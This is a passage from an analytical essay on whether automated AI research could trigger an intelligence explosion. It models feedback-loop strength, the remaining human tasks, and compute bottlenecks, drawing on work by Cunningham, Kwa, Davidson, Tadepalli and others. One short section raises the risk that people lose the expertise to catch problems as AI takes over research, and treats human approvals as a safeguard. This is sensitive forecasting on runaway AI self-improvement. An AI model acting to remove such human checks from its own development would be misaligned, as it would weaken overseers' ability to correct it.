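so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and no other input grows. With a loop strength of 0.56, the next three doublings take 16, 22 and 30 months. In reality, companies are buying more chips and hiring more people, so progress can speed up even though the loop on its own would fade.

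Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. The survey was also about a different version of Claude from the one the 16 points belong to. In a note for METR, where two of them work, they call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

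The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the effect was almost certainly growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points together made research only 10 percent more productive. To reach the fourfold gain, each of the other 8 would then have to raise productivity by more than 16 percent, which is above the threshold. So even if the fourfold figure were exactly right, we could not tell from it whether the loop was still below 1 at the end of the period.

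### Why Naam's figure is lower

Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below 0.56. But his chart of loop strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from his inputs to the model.

The paper also describes a second way to estimate the middle number, which can produce Naam's range. It uses company spending on running AI for research instead of staff estimates of how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues draw on older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer, which implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research spending, one point raises total research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop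 strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would have to be 5 to 10 times as large to reach 1.

The one-tenth share is only an illustration, and Naam may have reached his range differently. A cautious reading of the productivity surveys gives nearly the same result. If AI made staff four times as productive, but labour accounts for only a third of research effort, total effort rose about 1.6-fold and the loop strength is 0.19. If AI only doubled their productivity, effort rose about 1.3-fold and the loop strength is 0.09.

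Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about labour, warning that speeding up people's tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. They used the full fourfold gain to show that even a generous figure falls short of the threshold. Given their other inputs, 0.56 is therefore a high estimate of the average loop strength over the period, and Naam's range may be more accurate for those months. He also relies on data from OpenAI, which Smith says show that AI could automate only short chunks of the research process.

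His range could go out of date quickly, though. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers made up half of all research spending, the same calculation would give a loop strength between about 0.5 and 1. Both figures are estimates of the loop's strength so far, with people still doing much of the work, and taking people out could change the middle number a great deal.

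The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement. According to Smith, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely, though in the chip industry ideas got harder to find while r stayed well above 1.

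### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table starts with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues and changes the inputs to other values that they cite.

| Change | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
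| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The same, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 0.39 |

The loop rises above 1 only if the tenfold estimate is combined with the full fourfold gain in productivity. The tenfold estimate comes from a 2026 analysis by Ho that covers every stage of developing a model, whereas the threefold estimate covers only pre-training. The broader measure is better in principle, because automated researchers would work on every stage, but it fits poorly with the elasticity of 6.5. At that elasticity, tenfold gains in efficiency alone would add about 15 ECI points a year. That is almost as much as Claude gained in total between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which leaves little room for larger training runs to contribute.

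The lower productivity figures come from a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, who said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These workers may have had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had, or used them less, so the surveys don't necessarily contradict each other.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. An r of 1 assumes that effort tripled each year, which leaves out the recent surge in AI researchers. If running them took an average of just 5 percent of OpenAI's research spending during the six months of 100-fold growth, total effort was growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. In that case, r would fall to about 0.7 unless efficiency also began to improve faster. However, the formula for r only works when growth is steady, so it is least reliable when growth is changing, which is when people most want to measure r.

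The elasticity of 6.5 has another problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the progress therefore appears only when companies also use more computing power. In an extreme case, an algorithm that is ten times better has no effect until the training run is ten times larger. If AI researchers made such discoveries with a fixed number of chips, capability would soon stop rising, even though efficiency on paper kept growing.

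This may partly reflect what people chose to look for. Companies expected to have much more computing power each year, so they had good reason to develop algorithms that work best at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds of improvement and find them. We can't tell from past data how many such improvements exist.

### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already have much of the information needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish and name three large gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among inputs, and how much AI contributes to research.

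For the first, companies could state how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024. Outsiders have had to guess, and any error carries over into their estimates of efficiency. Testing new algorithms at several scales would also show how much of the progress depends on larger training runs. These figures could help show whether efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year, which is the only change in the table that moves the loop across the threshold.

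For the second, companies could report their spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and how each has changed. One estimate is that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI for research, and depending on that number, Naam's range could be right or several times too low. They would also like separate figures for researchers and engineers, and a price index for AI research, because chips get cheaper while salaries don't, which makes total spending a poor guide to how much research a company is buying.

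The third gap needs experiments. A company could give some teams a newer model at random, keep others on the older one, and compare their progress. That would measure how a more capable model affects the whole research process, which surveys of individual productivity can't do. Companies could also publish how well AI does on real training problems when it works alone, and let outsiders interview staff about where it still falls short.

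A company could measure how much limited computing power slows research by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. This would be expensive, though using AI researchers instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, the threefold cut that Ho and Whitfill applied would be too large.

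## Whether the last human tasks hold back the whole loop

If AI does nearly all of the research but people still do a little, the human part could limit how fast the whole process runs. Removing the last people might then matter far more than removing the first nine-tenths. That depends largely on whether the human part keeps shrinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose people used to do a whole project, and AI now does all but a share h of it, working s times as fast as they did. The human part still takes h of the original time and the AI part takes (1 − h)/s, so the project goes

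1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, only the human tenth takes any time, and research goes at most ten times as fast.

| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | 100 times | 1,000 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

The value of automating the last 1 percent of the work depends on how fast the AI is. Automating it raises the speed of research from 9.2 to 10 times the human rate if AI is ten times as fast as people, and from 91 to 1,000 times if AI is a thousand times as fast.

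*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this limit to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a job as the part that stays at human speed. It also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that faster computers let people take on bigger problems as well as finish old ones sooner. A research team might likewise run ten times as many experiments per decision, making decisions a smaller share of the work.

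### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task, but in practice a surplus of one kind of work can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model research as a set of tasks and show how much the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ (sigma).

If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Automating some more of them makes research more productive but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, because people become the scarce input. Runaway growth then requires AI to take over all the tasks. If σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5. Growth then runs away if a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a percent.

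Charles Jones calls essential tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put σ at 0.3 for the US economy. They imagine infinitely productive machines taking over all the mental work that people now do at a computer, which they count as a third of the economy. Output would then rise by only about 18 percent.

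That calculation leaves the amount of other work unchanged. In a laboratory, researchers whose work AI took over could move to the tasks that remained. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. With unlimited AI labour, research could go at most

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as with people alone. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's limit. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, the limit is 10 when σ is zero, 27 when it is 0.3, 100 when it is 0.5, and about 370 when it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Even limited substitution between tasks therefore raises the ceiling a great deal.

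### When the last 1 percent changes the kind of growth

The earlier technology has r = 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5). If AI starts out as fast as people, doubles in speed whenever A doubles, and does all the work, growth keeps speeding up. If people instead keep 1 percent of the work permanently, Amdahl's law gives almost the same path at first. After a tenfold gain in A, growth is 2.9 times as fast as at the start, compared with 3.2 times when AI does all the work.

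The two paths then separate. With people doing 1 percent, growth peaks at five times its starting rate after a roughly hundredfold gain, and falls back to the starting rate after a nearly 10,000-fold gain. With people doing 10 percent, growth peaks at only 1.7 times its starting rate, after a ninefold gain.

For this technology, going from 99 to 100 percent automation turns a large burst of growth into runaway growth. For a harder technology with β = 2, growth slows from the start even with full automation. Leaving 1 percent of the work to people there slows growth by less than a tenth over the first tenfold gain, so automating that 1 percent speeds growth up only a little.

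These examples keep the human share constant. Aghion and colleagues also consider what happens if AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and technology keeps growing at a steady rate.

In Tadepalli's model, the human share of tasks shrinks as the technology improves, which can produce runaway growth even though AI never does every task. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0, each doubling of A has to remove more than 29 percent of the remaining human tasks. With σ = 0.61, 13 percent is enough. AI labour also has to grow fast enough, which requires the same condition on r as in the closed loop.

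To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Combining this trend with data on how long different tasks take people gives a return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 8.2. The return on efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.5. Growth runs away only if both returns exceed 1, which happens in 49 percent of simulations. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

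By this estimate, slow gains in efficiency are more likely to stop the loop than the remaining human tasks are. But the estimate assumes that how hard a task is to automate depends only on its length. A researcher may need only a minute to see that an approach will not work, so some short but difficult judgements could still need humans while the time horizon kept doubling. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

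It may not be possible to tell from past growth whether people will always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines eventually take over every task, one in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks, and one in which the human share approaches zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, the three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people have to keep some essential tasks.

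### What people still did in 2026

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People still decided which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. In one safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

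People also reviewed code, and this became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Staff were producing far more ideas than the company could pursue.

A company may want to keep some approvals in human hands even if AI could handle them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. Human approvals kept for this reason would be a deliberate safeguard, and they would hold research back more as the AI became faster.

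There were signs that AI could take over some of the remaining tasks. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. It preferred that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

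This test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The models were getting better at spotting detours, but the results don't show that their overall judgement matched the researchers'.

Favaro and Clark argue that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could spend most of their time on the few percent of work that sets direction. But if that share stayed at 5 percent, Amdahl's law would limit research to 20 times its original speed, so the gains would eventually stop compounding.

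### Operational closure

The share of tasks that people do is not enough to tell how strong a loop is, because AI's work also has to improve the next system. Burtsev calls the share of the potential gain that survives the whole development process "operational closure". His reproduction number, with its threshold of 1, is

operational closure × potential gain from better AI ÷ rate at which research gets harder

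A research loop with people in it could be stronger than a fully autonomous one. Suppose better AI could add twice as much to research productivity as rising difficulty takes away. The loop then amplifies improvements only if more than half of the potential gain reaches the next system. If people check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, 80 percent might get through, for a reproduction number of 1.6. In a fully autonomous laboratory, much of the work might fail its tests or be too risky to run. If only 40 percent of the gain got through, the number would be 0.8.

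Operational closure can also fall as AI becomes more productive. If reviewers can check 100 changes a week and agents start producing 400, only a quarter get checked. Replacing the reviewers with AI helps only if the AI can tell good changes from bad ones. Burtsev's scenarios assume that operational closure is 0.5 today and approaches 1 as AI improves, so they leave out the possibility that checking falls behind.

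### What eight times as much code implies

Favaro and Clark reported that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. They said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implied for research.

Kwa estimates "researcher uplift", which is how many times as fast researchers would have to do everything to be equally productive without AI. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If σ between coding and other work is 1, uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's original share of the time:

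8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Other values of σ give nearly the same answer, as Kwa's figures show.

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The answers are close because researchers can change how they spend their time. If other work is a bottleneck, they gain little from extra code, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free most of their time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same output. The agreement is also partly luck, because the estimate depends least on σ when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

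Kwa's analysis also gives evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that extra code can partly substitute for other work, provided researchers write code only when it is worth their time.

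They may not always do so. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he lists several possible problems with it. One is that AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Another is that AI may help most with low-stakes code. Allowing for the second problem lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and allowing for both lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

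People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as handwritten code and half of it were nearly worthless, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold and the uplift would fall from 2.8 to 1.6. The original estimate also depends on the share of researchers' time that had gone to coding. It would be 2 if that share were a third and 4 if it were two-thirds.

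But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess, counting only help with code, is about 2.5.

Surveys don't settle the matter. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this is a large claim if taken literally, because the gain would be as valuable to the company as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour.

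Research as a whole speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, when computing power stays fixed, the speed of research is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. A fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, which is inconsistent with Anthropic's statement.

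Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half their time coding, σ is probably close to 1, and plentiful AI work can largely make up for scarce human work. If coding has fallen to about a sixth of their time, σ is closer to 0.5. If that value also holds for research tasks in general, leaving a tenth of them to humans would limit research to a hundred times its original speed.

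## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed computing power

Even if AI did every research task, it would still need chips to test its ideas. With a fixed number of chips, a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research only if careful thinking can replace some tests or reduce the computing power they need.

### What experimental compute is for

Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. To see whether a change to a model's design helps, they train models of various sizes with and without it. Only the changes that do well go into the final training run, which produces the model the company releases.

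Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for training and research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, but it had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises research to $2 billion. It combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

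Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12 percent of the research and development computing budget at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

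Companies may run so many experiments because chips are easier to buy than talented researchers, so high spending on experiments doesn't prove that research would stall without them.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe a trade-off like the one between chips and thinking with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is experimental compute and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The weight α (alpha) is the percentage by which research initially speeds up when compute rises by 1 percent. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is below 1 when ρ is negative.

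Forethought quotes an argument by researchers at Epoch AI that starts from a 2014 study of US manufacturing. Its authors, Oberfield and Raval, put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

As labour grows, L^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times as fast.

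The table shows how many times as fast research becomes for other values of ρ, still with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

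The ceiling rises very steeply as ρ approaches zero. Changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, but with a hundred times the labour, the two values give speeds of 6.0 and 7.7. Researchers could hardly distinguish between them using data as noisy as the AI industry's research data.

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on computing power. Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power made up two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If α is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

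Epoch AI's researchers concluded that a ρ of −0.4 would end any runaway before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Forethought could not work out where the tenfold figure came from. One possible derivation uses the earlier formula for a capped speed-up, in which growth returns to its original rate once efficiency has risen by a factor of M^(1/β), where M is the cap. With a cap of 5.7, that happens after a 5.7-fold gain if β is 1, but after a 32-fold gain if β is 0.5. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder (β) as well as on ρ.

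### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies responded to prices. Over that period, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace researchers, the companies should have used much more of it per employee; otherwise, the ratio should have changed little.

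In their first version, Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in the usual way, by the number of operations. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. This gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1, so labour and compute would easily substitute for each other and fixed compute would not cap research output.

The second version measures research compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the latest models. An idea that works in a model the size of GPT-2 may fail in one the size of GPT-4, so researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, an experiment one-hundredth the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to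 wages, but the companies did not cut back on them much in favour of hiring. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications for a closed loop with a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, growth runs away when λ exceeds β, the usual condition. If σ is below 1 and the computing power needed per experiment never falls, growth runs away only if β is negative, which means that research gets easier as algorithms improve. A fixed team of people could then produce runaway growth too, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

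They found arguments for both versions. The first uses better data. But allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version described research correctly.

The data are weak in both cases. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated each company's training compute and assumed that research used a third as much, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development work as on final runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

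This is a bigger problem for the second version. A constant ratio means that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the quantities the study needed to measure. The remaining variation in the data is mostly in how headcount changed with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The first estimate isn't secure either, because a different way of calculating the price of computation lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the two results as qualitatively similar, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still limit research, though only at about 325 times its original speed.

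### Davidson's objections to a low ceiling

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the manufacturing evidence has little bearing on AI research. Studies like Oberfield and Raval's typically compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold. A closed loop could raise that ratio many thousandfold, and nobody has tested the formula over a range that wide.

The studies also count workers without accounting for how smart or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, better researchers can make much more progress with the same chips. But eight guesses about existing staff are weak evidence of what superhuman researchers could do.

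Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones suggests this is because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them all well, but over time its managers can redesign the work around them. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks instead of years. But to discover which new ways of working are better, they may need experiments that would use the same scarce chips.

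In his most direct argument, Davidson estimates the ceiling by asking how much faster algorithms would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only its current chips. The researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early, and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from optimising its work, and it has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

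That range assumes equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. His view of the ceiling comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so someone who expects less from clever experimental design could accept the argument and still arrive at a lower ρ.

Davidson adds that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them needs to avoid the shortage of computing power. Some gains come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and testing it may take little computing power. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could move towards approaches that rely less on compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. This would raise the limit on progress, but the routes that use little compute may also be the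 first to run out of improvements.

Epoch AI's researchers offered the figure of −0.4, from manufacturing, as one example of how hard it often is to replace one input with another, and acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Davidson's objections weaken that example, but any negative ρ still implies a ceiling, as he accepts. By his calculations, values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI has increased research labour about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase already gives speeds of 10 and 32 for those two values, which suggests that the difference matters sooner.

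He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines an explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. He also said it was hard to know whether he really disagreed with Epoch AI about the conclusion.

### Better algorithms can make experiments cheaper

A fixed number of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the computation a model needs, the same chips can train twice as many models of the same ability. Davidson argues that a closed loop would therefore increase both inputs to research, and that it is a mistake to assume one of them is fixed when arguing for a ceiling.

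Putting this into the Jones equation shows how much it matters. Let K be the chips a company uses for experiments and L the chips it uses to run AI researchers, both fixed. Then

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × F(A^e × K, A × L)^λ

F is the constant-elasticity formula, but the labour now comes from chips that run AI researchers. The new exponent e is the percentage rise in the number of useful experiments when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

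If e is 1, doubling A doubles both inputs, and F doubles whatever the value of ρ. Growth then runs away if r is above 1, as in the basic closed loop, so the shortage of chips does not change the threshold. If e is 0, the computing power needed per experiment never falls, and any negative ρ gives the ceilings in the table. For values of e between 0 and 1, a negative ρ means that the slower-growing input eventually determines how fast F grows, and growth runs away only if e × r exceeds 1. If e is 0.5, meaning that the computing power needed per experiment falls half as fast as that needed for AI labour, r has to be above 2. Chips, with an r of about 5, would easily exceed that threshold, but AI software, with an r of around 1, probably would not.

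The size of e therefore matters more for the long run than the exact value of ρ. Davidson expects skeptics to reply that only near-frontier experiments count. On that view e is zero, because more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments. A company uses the same algorithms to train a more capable model at full size, and its experiments have to keep up with that model.

He answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the skeptics' view. It doesn't show that experiments were never a constraint, because companies were also hiring rapidly, and the extra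 researchers may have made up for the missing experiments. A feedback loop could also run on making models more efficient instead of more capable. A company could keep its models' ability fixed for a while, look only for ways to run them with less computation, and use the computation saved to run more AI researchers.

Cheaper experiments also change the estimates of loop strength. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI gave a strength of 0.32 with a fixed stock of chips, on the assumption that efficiency gains would add only to labour. If e is 1, they add to experiments as well. But experiments must then have been getting cheaper in the past too, which means that OpenAI's research effort was growing faster than its spending suggests. Adding efficiency growth of 1.1 to compute growth of 1.3 gives

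r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 2.4 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.58

Since both inputs now rise in step with efficiency, the loop strength is also 0.58. The correction nearly doubles the original estimate but leaves it below 1.

An error in the opposite direction may have inflated existing estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues note, because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how large this bias might be. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 size, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

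Davidson considers this bias small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. In his example, though, the correction reduces the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. That would leave a loop with an r of 3 well above the threshold, but it would take one with an r of 1.2 below it. He wants AI companies to publish comparisons at a fixed size, which would replace his invented numbers with real ones.

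### Why both sides can cite Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how many it used. He also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

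His first point supports those who think software alone could produce an explosion. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, as part of the evidence, that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning afterwards. In the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't become much larger.

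Kaplan's second point supports the skeptics, because researchers needed computing power to find those algorithms. The two points are compatible if most of the chips go to experiments. At the prices and chip speeds that Denain and Wu use, a pre-training run of 10^26 operations would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money went to serving customers, so the figure doesn't measure research compute, but it is large enough that the rest could pay for a great deal of experimentation in addition to each training run of that size.

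Anthropic's record therefore shows that algorithms can improve quickly without huge final training runs. It can't show how quickly they would improve with a fixed supply of chips, because the company's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two contributions. METR had attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip becomes more valuable to the company, which then has a strong incentive to buy more of them. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses the full version of the Greenblatt formula behind Kwa's estimate, in which the speed of research is proportional to

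labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here σ = 1, so research speed has no ceiling, but fixed compute still holds it back considerably. A tenfold rise in labour alone makes research about 3.5 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast if compute also rises tenfold.

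## How the time round the loop limits growth

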